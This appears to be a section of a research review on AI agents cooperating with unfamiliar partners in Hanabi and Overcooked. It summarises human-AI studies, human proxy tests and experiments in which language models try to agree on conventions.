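The self-play agent also used a low bonus for varied moves, and Forkel and colleagues found that a higher bonus greatly improves cooperation with strangers in Hanabi. The 36 self-play runs that supplied Fictitious Co-Play's partners used the same training method. Self-play with a high bonus has the best cross-play score in Hanabi, but the initial leaderboard includes no such agent, so it doesn't show how well this method would do with human-like partners.

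### One community's conventions

All the human games come from players who follow the H-Group conventions, the system taught on hanab.live. Some of its rules would be hard for a stranger to guess. For example, a player who has to discard normally gives up the oldest card that has received no hints. If a hint points out several new cards, including that one, it is about that card, which the player should either play or save. If the hint leaves that card out, the player should play the newest of the cards it points out.

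A high score in the challenge therefore shows that an agent fits in with one expert community. This may favour off-belief learning. The H-Group rules that the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 advise players to prefer colour hints to rank hints, and off-belief agents also learn to use colour hints to mark playable cards. Fukushima and Puphal found that 31.5 per cent of plays in the challenge's released two-player games were of cards whose colour the partner had just named. These plays failed 43 percentage points less often than the hints' literal content predicted, compared with 40 points for level-5 off-belief agents. With a community that marked playable cards by rank, off-belief learning might well score lower, as it did with Rank Bot.

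The proxies also learned only from games that went fairly well. Players on the site sometimes lose all their lives, but the full collection contains no game with a score of zero. Fukushima and Puphal compared the released two-player games with their other hanab.live sample, which included lost games. Cards that had received no hints made up 5.4 per cent of plays in that sample, but only 1.7 per cent in the challenge's games. Riskier play, including the finesse, is therefore rarer in the games the proxies imitate.

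Tests with human proxies can also be misleading about how much better one agent is than another. In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study, the clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play was larger with a human proxy than with people. The Hanabi proxies also may not adapt to an inflexible partner as a person would. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check is to have people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work.

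## What happens when people play with these agents?

Agents designed to work with strangers have usually scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents have. But people don't always prefer them, and in real-time games an agent may be too fast for its human partner.

### Other-Play's first test

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order. The researchers told them nothing about how either agent played or had learned to play.

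Some decks are much harder than others, so the researchers used each deck for two games. One person played it with the Other-Play agent, and a different person played it with the self-play agent.

| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games lost by running out of lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which it scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The other two decks were ties. If the agents were equally good, Other-Play would win at least 15 of the 18 untied decks only 0.4 per cent of the time.

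Both averages include points that teams made before losing their last life, although such games score zero under the official rule. The self-play agent's teams lost 17 of their 20 games this way, so under that rule they could have averaged at most 3.75, with perfect scores in the other three. The Other-Play agent's teams lost nine of 20 and could have averaged at most 13.75.

The self-play agent's poor result with people was hard to predict from its cross-play score. It had averaged 20.99 with partners from other seeds, only about one point less than Other-Play agents of the type tested, whose networks also varied. With people, it scored 6.6 points less than the Other-Play agent.

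### Similar scores, different opinions

Hu and colleagues measured only how well the teams played. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, also asked people what they thought of their partners. Siu's team compared an Other-Play agent, which Hu supplied, with SmartBot, the program with hand-written rules. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

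Twenty-nine adults took part by video call, in sessions lasting 1.5 to 2.5 hours. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied which agent came first. After every game, participants rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

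The scores with the two agents didn't differ significantly ($p = 0.71$). Individual results varied widely, so this doesn't prove the agents were equally good partners. Of the ten people whose totals differed most between the agents, six did better with Other-Play.

In the final comparison, people preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, a better player and better at understanding the game. Only their answers about mental effort showed no clear difference.

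Three people had reached 24 points in at least one game with the Other-Play agent, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The table shows their totals over three games with each agent, along with those of the person with the highest combined total:

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
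| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |

### Why people can dislike a partner they score well with

Players judge a partner move by move, but the score depends on the team's final result. Suppose you point out a playable card. One agent plays it immediately, while another discards it and later draws and plays a second copy. Both teams may end up with the same score, but the second agent seems to have ignored you. One participant complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and began to see no point in working with it. Siu and colleagues found that low ratings for mental effort often came from people who had given up on the agent in this way.

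Participants' opinions of a game were only loosely related to its score. How strongly they agreed that the team was playing well, or that the game had gone well, correlated with the score at about 0.28, so the score accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Their ratings of the agent's play weren't significantly related to the score.

Siu and colleagues distinguish between two qualities that matter in a teammate, legibility (making its intentions clear) and predictability (doing what its partner expects). Other-Play training does not directly reward either, and it assumes that the partner learned the same way, which no human player did.

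Whether an agent's style seems clear may also depend on who is judging it. Hu and colleagues, who had played with a closely related Other-Play agent, thought its style was easy to understand, even though seasoned players wouldn't normally use colour hints as it did. The experienced players in the later experiment found their Other-Play agent hard to understand.

Siu and colleagues counted 19 participants as experts and 10 as novices, based on how they rated their own experience. The experts rated Other-Play lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort, how well the team played, and how well player and agent understood each other. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

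The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations instead of working out every move from scratch, so much of their knowledge is useless with a partner whose moves don't fit the patterns they know. They also note that more experienced players scored higher with SmartBot but not significantly higher with Other-Play. However, the correlations between experience and score were 0.25 and 0.19, and this difference is too small to support the explanation.

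SmartBot's popularity is a little surprising, because it assumes its partner is another SmartBot. But a person wrote its rules, so its moves are probably closer to what other people expect.

### Do people dislike learned agents in general?

The 2021 experiment compared only one learned agent with one hand-written agent, so it couldn't show whether people object to learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 people. Participants rated off-belief agents above both SmartBot and Other-Play, so people can prefer a learned partner to one with hand-written rules. The game score again only weakly predicted how people rated the teamwork.

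One possible reason is that off-belief agents build their conventions on the literal content of hints, so a person who doesn't know them can still often see why the agent gave a hint. The researchers were looking for properties like this, which a designer could measure without human testers and use to predict whether people will like an agent.

Obvious blunders, such as throwing away playable cards or lives, also seem to lower people's ratings of Hanabi agents, according to earlier evidence cited in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026). The paper also introduces two questionnaires, one about how cooperative a partner is during a task and the other about the feeling of being a team.

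To test the questionnaires, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers, and two with a version of Rainbow that had learned by playing with Piers. The researchers expected people to rate the human partner highest and Rainbow lowest, because Piers uses rules derived from human play and Rainbow's play is harder to interpret. Both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones, as expected.

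After the games but before the ratings, participants learned whether their partner was human or artificial, so their attitudes to machines may have affected how they rated people compared with agents. This is less of a problem for comparing Piers with Rainbow, since both were artificial. But Rainbow had practised with only one partner, so we can infer little from this comparison about agents trained with methods such as Other-Play.

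### How people read an agent's hints

Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 Hanabi games between 228 people and three hand-written agents from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues. A program chose the agent at random for each game:

- **Outer** gives informative hints without considering what the person will probably do next.
- **Intentional** decides what it wants the person to do, then chooses a hint to suggest it.
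- **Full** chooses hints in the same way and also treats the person's hints as suggestions to play or discard.

| Agent | Hinted cards that were playable | Human plays that failed | Failures when people played straight after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 43.5% | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| Intentional | 59.3% | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| Full | 57.4% | 14.4% | 7.6% |

Outer's hints gave people slightly more literal information, ruling out an average of 39 per cent of the remaining possibilities for the person's hand, compared with 36 to 37 per cent for the other agents' hints. But when people responded to one of Outer's hints by playing a card, they lost a life about four times as often. This is probably because people often treat a hint as an invitation to play, which is how Intentional and Full often use hints but Outer doesn't. Under the official scoring rule, people averaged 12.1 points with Intentional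 and 2.9 with Outer.

Twenty-two people had played at least three games with both Full and Outer. Their plays failed less often than the literal content of the hints predicted, and for all 22 the difference was more favourable with Full. The result doesn't show whether they had adapted to Full or had followed one rule with both agents that happened to suit Full's hints.

Some plays that usually work between people often fail with these agents. When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, it failed 84 per cent of the time with an agent and 22 per cent of the time between people on hanab.live. The comparison is rough, because many hanab.live players know a shared system of conventions and the people who played with the agents may not have known one.

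Two of the 228 people made 53 per cent of all the human plays. To check that the results didn't depend on those two, Fukushima and colleagues also gave each person equal weight. People still did better, relative to the predicted risk, with Full and Intentional than with Outer.

### Is the agent just too fast?

Hanabi players take turns, so an agent's speed can't explain why people misunderstand its hints. In Overcooked, both cooks act at the same time, so an agent may make several moves while its human partner chooses one.

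Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested how much an agent's speed matters. They trained one self-play policy and used it in two studies. In the first, the agent acted on every frame of the game. In the second, it waited between moves for intervals drawn from games between people.

The researchers recruited 436 people online and analysed results from 62 human pairs, 91 people who played with the fast agent and 85 who played with the slowed one. Everyone played 20 rounds with the same partner and earned 20 cents for each soup their team delivered. The researchers compared each kind of mixed team with whichever unmixed team, two people or two agents, delivered more soups:

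$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{soups by human–AI teams}}{\max(\text{soups by human pairs},\ \text{soups by AI pairs})}.$$

| | Fast agent | Slowed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relative score | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work within the team (higher is more even) | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Who did what | People did more of every task | The agent focused on onions, people on plating and delivery |

Slowing the agent reduced the shortfall from 87 to 25 per cent, but this doesn't show that speed caused most of the failure. It also slowed the AI pairs, so the two figures use different standards. In an invented example, human pairs deliver 10 soups, fast AI pairs 60 and slow AI pairs 10. A mixed team that delivers 7.5 soups at either speed then has a relative score of 0.125 in the first study and 0.75 in the second. The relative score could therefore rise this much without the mixed team delivering any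 more soups.

Roessling and colleagues say that matching the agent's speed to people's didn't improve overall team performance, though they don't report how many soups the teams delivered. They have stronger evidence that the work became more evenly divided, with people no longer doing more of every task than the agent.

The remaining 25 per cent shortfall doesn't measure the effect of conventions either. The agent had learned with a partner that acted as fast as it did, so a person who stood still for many frames put it in situations it had rarely seen. Slowing the agent may have made these situations more familiar, in which case the speed problem was partly a problem of unfamiliar states. The agent also trained for only 5 million steps, while the Overcooked agents in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) trained for 500 million. More training might have improved the agent or made its habits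 more fixed.

The groups may also have differed. Roessling and colleagues excluded people whose games were incomplete or who didn't carry out the basic tasks, which removed 45 per cent of the recruits for the human pairs, compared with 10 per cent of those who played with the fast agent and 22 per cent of those who played with the slow one. Much of the difference may arise because excluding one member of a human pair removes both. Even so, the remaining human pairs may have been unusually committed.

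Most Overcooked trials compare agents that act equally fast, so speed alone can't explain why one does better with people than another. Speed could still affect the ranking if some agents, such as those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, cope better with slow partners.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by letting people take as long as they need. In the Overcooked trial from *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), the game waited for every player's move. The 30 participants played alone with an agent or in teams of two people and one agent. Each game took three to six minutes, depending on how long they thought about their moves.

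### How people adapt

People learn during these experiments. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores were significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first. People played the second set with a different agent, so they must have learned something that carried over, perhaps how to use the interface or how to play with a machine.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, found that human–AI teams in Overcooked delivered about the same number of soups from round to round, but that the human partners gradually made more of the deliveries. Pairs of people improved as they worked out a shared strategy. A person who learns to work around a rigid agent can keep the score steady while doing more of the work, which may help explain why ratings and scores differ.

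Siu and colleagues note that Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards. Experiments on cooperation between strangers deliberately prevent both, so they leave out much of what makes human teams good.

Most trials are also too short for people to get to know an agent. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people each played six rounds of Overcooked with six different agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people played one 200-step round with each of six agents, then rated how well each had adapted to them. Many earlier trials used games of 400 or 600 steps, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 steps, partly to give the agents more time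 to adapt.

### How many games are enough?

Hanabi scores vary so much that small trials can detect only large differences between agents. In the board-game club test, which had only 20 games per agent, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages was about 3.3 points either way. The measured difference was twice that, but a difference of two points could easily have gone unnoticed.

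The official scoring rule makes the problem worse, because lost games score zero. In the games that Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed, scores under this rule had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. With that much variation, measuring the difference between two agents to within one point would take about

$$2 \times (1.96 \times 8.5)^2 \approx 555$$

games with each agent. Using the same decks for both agents, as Hu and colleagues did, reduces the number needed. Having each person play with both agents can also help, because it removes some of the variation between players.

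## Do language models cooperate better with strangers?

Language models sometimes cooperate better with strangers. They learn from text written by people and read a game as words, so two models that have never played together may interpret a hint the same way. In tests, though, they often interpret hints differently, and each treats its own interpretation as the obvious one.

The names of the moves can serve as focal points, but they can also suggest more than one answer.

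### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested models on nine small games, each built around one coordination problem. They set the models up either as text agents, which read the rules, their role and the game so far before picking a move, or as code agents, which read the rules once and write a program for both players. They told the models in the prompts that the goal was to score well with independently built partners.

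GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote six programs per game. The table shows the average scores when both players ran the same program, when they ran different programs by the same model, and when they ran programs by different models.

| Game | What the players have to settle | One program | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | What the light means | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
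| Ad-Hoc Conventions | The same kind of code, over ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, but Alice can't see which signal her button shows | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | What a move reveals about a card, with one best code | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Who goes through a gap first | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
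| Brittle Bridge | Who crosses first, since the bridge can't hold both for long | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
| Matrix Game | Which of several equally good cells to aim for | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | Which of five identical levers to pull, over ten rounds | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

With only six programs per model, many of these averages are rough, but the drop in the first two games is large. Removing the wall in Cat and Dog always earns 5 points, but programs from different models averaged less than zero. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice signals which of two levers is correct. She could reveal the answer every time for a total of 50 points, twice what programs from different models averaged.

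The models' written reasoning shows how they came to disagree. The rules listed the levers as blue and red, and the signals as square and circle. Grok 4.1 Fast paired the two lists in that order, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 used a square to mean "the same lever as last time".

In Narrow Tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one that gives that player priority. When the two programs play together, they either both wait or both try to enter the gap, depending on which player each controls, and neither player gets through.

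Permuted Levers shows the opposite pattern. DeepSeek's program switches to the lever its partner has just pulled, so two copies can keep swapping levers without ever matching. A partner that follows a different rule can break the loop.

Because text agents are expensive to run, Hayler and colleagues mostly paired each one with a copy of itself. In Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed to coordinate at most 2 per cent of the time. In the other seven games, their failure rates ranged from 4 to 53 per cent, even though a copy should be an easier partner than a different model.

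### Two "natural" codes

In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that neither code was inherently better and that removing the wall guaranteed 5 points. It used the light anyway and matched "on" with the first animal, the cat. GPT-5.2 took the light as a warning and called "light on = dog" the natural convention. It guessed wrong without considering the option of declining to guess, and the team lost 10 points.

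Hayler and colleagues asked each model for a move 100 times in each situation. Gemini 3 Pro used the same code every time, so it did well when paired with itself. Many other models had no code. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from the light as Bob.

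The researchers then changed the wording but not the payoffs. When "on" and "off" became a red light and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo did so less often. Qwen3-14B also ended the game for 1 point more often, especially when the rules were in German. A model that reasoned only from the payoffs would have played the same way in every version. Translation can also reverse a code based on alphabetical order, because "cat" comes before "dog" but *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

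In another version, the prompt told each model that its partner was an identical copy. Using the light makes sense if both copies will choose the same code. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, but it turned the light on for both animals. The models acted as if they shared a code with their copies, although they didn't have one.

### Does more reasoning help?

Hayler and colleagues also tested three newer models as Alice, with different settings for how much they reason before moving. The table shows how often each removed the wall.

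| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot and Grok 4.5 somewhat. Even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

GPT-5 mini's average score with a copy of itself fell from 3.23 at the low reasoning setting to 0.86 at the high one. The researchers found that smaller models that reasoned for longer were more likely to imagine a convention that their partner would share. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at the three settings, but each figure has a standard error of about 1, so there is no clear trend.

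General ability is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will play with a stranger. Models from the same family can also differ. Gemini 3 Pro always used the light, but in a later test Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, so it must have removed the wall each time.

### When words help

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each player holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before making their own. The team always scores 8 if both choose B. It can score 10 if the first player uses A and C to reveal their card, but "A means 1, C means 2" and the reverse code work equally well, so agents that can't use labels to choose between them have to settle for 8. The language models' programs mostly followed alphabetical order and averaged 9.5 with programs from other models.

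The same habit hurts in the original Tiny Hanabi, where only the reverse code always leads to 10 points. Some programs used that code and others kept to alphabetical order. Paired with programs from other models, they averaged 6.5 points, less than the 8 they could have scored by always choosing B.

Text agents didn't reliably use alphabetical order. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed to coordinate with copies of themselves in about a fifth of games, and their average scores were 7.8 and 7.9, respectively.

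Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In another game, one lever pays slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow marks a different one. Either would work if both players chose it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid most.

The text agents' best results came in Hint-Guess, where each card has a number and a letter. One player knows which card in the partner's hand is the target and indicates it by showing a card from their own hand. Suppose Ana holds 1A and 3C, Ben holds 1A and 2B, and the target is 2B. Ana shows 3C, which shares no number or letter with Ben's cards. Ben reasons that she would have shown 1A if she had meant his 1A, so he picks 2B.

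Hayler and colleagues paired Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast with one another. The pairs won every game in which the hint depended on an exact match, a similarity or this kind of elimination. They won 92 per cent of the games that combined similarity with elimination. People average 75 per cent in Hint-Guess, but that figure also covers other kinds of hand.

The rare failures happened when a model overcomplicated the task. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed 1C to get its partner, Grok 4.1 Fast, to pick 1C. Grok sorted both hands, found 1C second in Claude's, and picked the second card in its own, 2A. The code agents often wrote rules like this and did poorly with each other.

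Language models can also find a cooperative plan that trial and error tends to miss. In a game from earlier research, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice knows which. Alice's jump earns a reward only if Bob then releases a trampoline. Standard learning programs usually learn a strategy in which Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls the lever. Several language models found that Alice should jump when she sees a trampoline, because a sensible Bob will then realise that the lever is safe to pull.

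### One hint, two readings

Hayler and colleagues also had text agents play a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. The maximum score is 9, and a team that loses its life scores zero. Many failures happened because players assumed different conventions.

In one game, the yellow stack had reached 1 and the other stacks were empty. GPT-5.2 held a yellow 1, which was no longer useful, and had already received a hint that the card was a 1. It had since drawn a playable red 1.

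1. Gemini 3 Pro told GPT-5.2 about its 1s, which pointed to both cards. Gemini reasoned that its partner already knew about the older one, so the hint would draw attention to the new one.
2. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a partner wouldn't point out useless cards, so both 1s must be playable. It played the older one first.
3. That was the yellow 1. The team lost its only life and scored zero.

GPT-5.2 was relying on what Hanabi players call the Good Touch Principle, the rule that you give hints only about cards the team will eventually play. Many people follow it, but Gemini's hint broke it. Knowing a human convention is little use, and can be harmful, if the partner isn't following it. Gemini could have avoided the ambiguity by saying "red", since the red 1 was GPT-5.2's only red card, but GPT-5.2 would then have had to guess the card's rank.

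The text agents scored well below the 7.7 that self-play agents with a large bonus for varied moves reach in this version.

### Agreeing on principles

Designers who can't agree on a signalling code might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues call this advice a coordination-friendly definition and add it to every agent's prompt. Their hand-written version tells the agent to avoid a move or program that depends on an arbitrary convention. To check for this, the agent has to ask whether a different code would work just as well, or whether two players in the same position could swap roles. Other-Play penalises similar choices during training, but with the definition the model has to recognise them by reasoning.

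In Cat and Dog, the advice raised scores. Every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, including each model with itself, played five games. Every game scored 5 when the prompt contained the definition. The average was 3.3 without it, and 4.3 when the prompt instead contained examples of good coordination from three other games.

When text agents played with copies of themselves, the definition reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made them too cautious:

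| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: without | Grok 4.1 Fast: with | GPT-5.2: without | GPT-5.2: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, both models worked out a code in the early rounds and used it to score extra points later, but once they were given the definition, they revealed the answer every time and gave up those points. Off-belief agents would have the same problem.

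In Brittle Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent because each player waited for the other to go first. The average score still improved, since waiting loses one point per turn and a collapse loses 1,000.

The definition helped code agents less. It raised the average score between different models' programs from −0.5 to 4.5 in Cat and Dog, but lowered it from 9.5 to 7.1 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the programs had been sharing an arbitrary convention.

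The researchers then had GPT-5.4 propose and revise definitions, keeping those that helped separately written programs cooperate in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning version was about a third as long as the hand-written one and included an instruction to prefer moves that "would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". Although the search had used only code agents, Grok 4.1 Fast also did better overall as a text agent with this definition than with the hand-written one. Neither definition improved scores in the small version of Hanabi.

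### Full games of Hanabi

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in full games with two to five players. Each model played ten games for each number of players, always with copies of itself. The scores follow the lenient rule, so teams kept their points if they ran out of lives.

Models that reason at length before answering generally averaged more than 13 points, and the best reached 15 to 18. Models that don't averaged less than 10. Grok-3-mini scored 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four when the prompt listed what each card could still be. When models had to keep their own notes instead, the average score fell by 1.2 points for o3 and by about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So some of their trouble with Hanabi comes from having to keep track of the game, which would hurt them with any partner.

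Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams of two models. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini with a Grok-3-mini raised the team's score by about 1.7 points. The swap could help because o4-mini played far below its best even with its own copies; it couldn't have raised the score if they had already been best responses to each other. The result suggests that the two models' ways of playing were not badly incompatible, but it comes from one pair of models with the same prompt.

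Results also vary greatly between tests. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games with a copy of itself under the lenient rule, but only 5.43 with the human proxies, in a test that scored lost games as zero. *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in five-player games and scored them out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 30.0, followed by GPT-4.1 with 28.6. If this scale multiplies the usual score by four, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.5 cards.

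Liang and colleagues also checked how well players understood each other. Whenever a model gave a hint, it recorded its reason and predicted how its partner would read the hint. The partner recorded how it read the hint, and another language model judged how well that reading matched the reason and the prediction. All 14 models were better at reading a partner's hint than at predicting how a partner would read theirs. Reading hints correctly also correlated more strongly with the score (0.76) than predicting the partner's reading did (0.58). Every team consisted of copies of one model, so these results don't show which skill matters more with strangers.

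The full-game tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better, since scores had already been rising quickly. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 lost all its lives in every game. The newer o3-mini, given a detailed prompt, averaged 12.0 points and never lost all its lives, but it was tested on only three deals.

Further training can also improve a small model. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on moves that a language model had rated, and raised its score by 7.5 points, to about 12.3. The trained model also won 72 per cent of games in a group number-guessing task, up from 61 per cent before the training.

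### Learning Hanabi from text

Reading the game as text can also help a trained Hanabi agent. Sudhakar and colleagues built an agent called R3D2 around a very small language model, TinyBERT, and trained it by self-play. R3D2 reads a description of the cards, hints and tokens, and reads each possible move as a short phrase, such as "reveal blue 2". Most other Hanabi agents receive the game as a long string of ones and zeros and choose from a fixed, numbered list of moves.

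The network turns the situation $s$ and each move $a$ into lists of numbers and estimates the move's value from how well they fit together. The method builds on an earlier design that uses

$$Q(s, a) = f(s)^\top g(a),$$

where $f$ encodes the situation and $g$ the move. Adding a player adds some text and a few more moves to score, so the same network can play with any number of players. With the usual format, the whole input changes.

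In two-player games, R3D2 agents from different runs scored about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, although nothing in their training penalised private conventions. The researchers think the text format helps because changing the colours in a position changes only a few words of its description, so the network can apply what it learns about red cards to blue ones. Giving a standard agent the text description but keeping its numbered list of moves helped less, which suggests that describing the moves in words matters too.

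R3D2 also cooperated better with off-belief agents than the self-play and Other-Play agents did. It scored higher than off-belief agents when paired with ordinary self-play agents. A version trained on games with two to five players scored even higher with partners trained by other methods. These comparisons cover only three runs of each method.

The gain came with somewhat lower scores in self-play. Ramesh and colleagues report that R3D2 scores 20 or more with two to four players and about 18 with five, while the best self-play agents score about 24. This kind of agreement between runs also doesn't require text, since a large bonus for varied moves produces it too.
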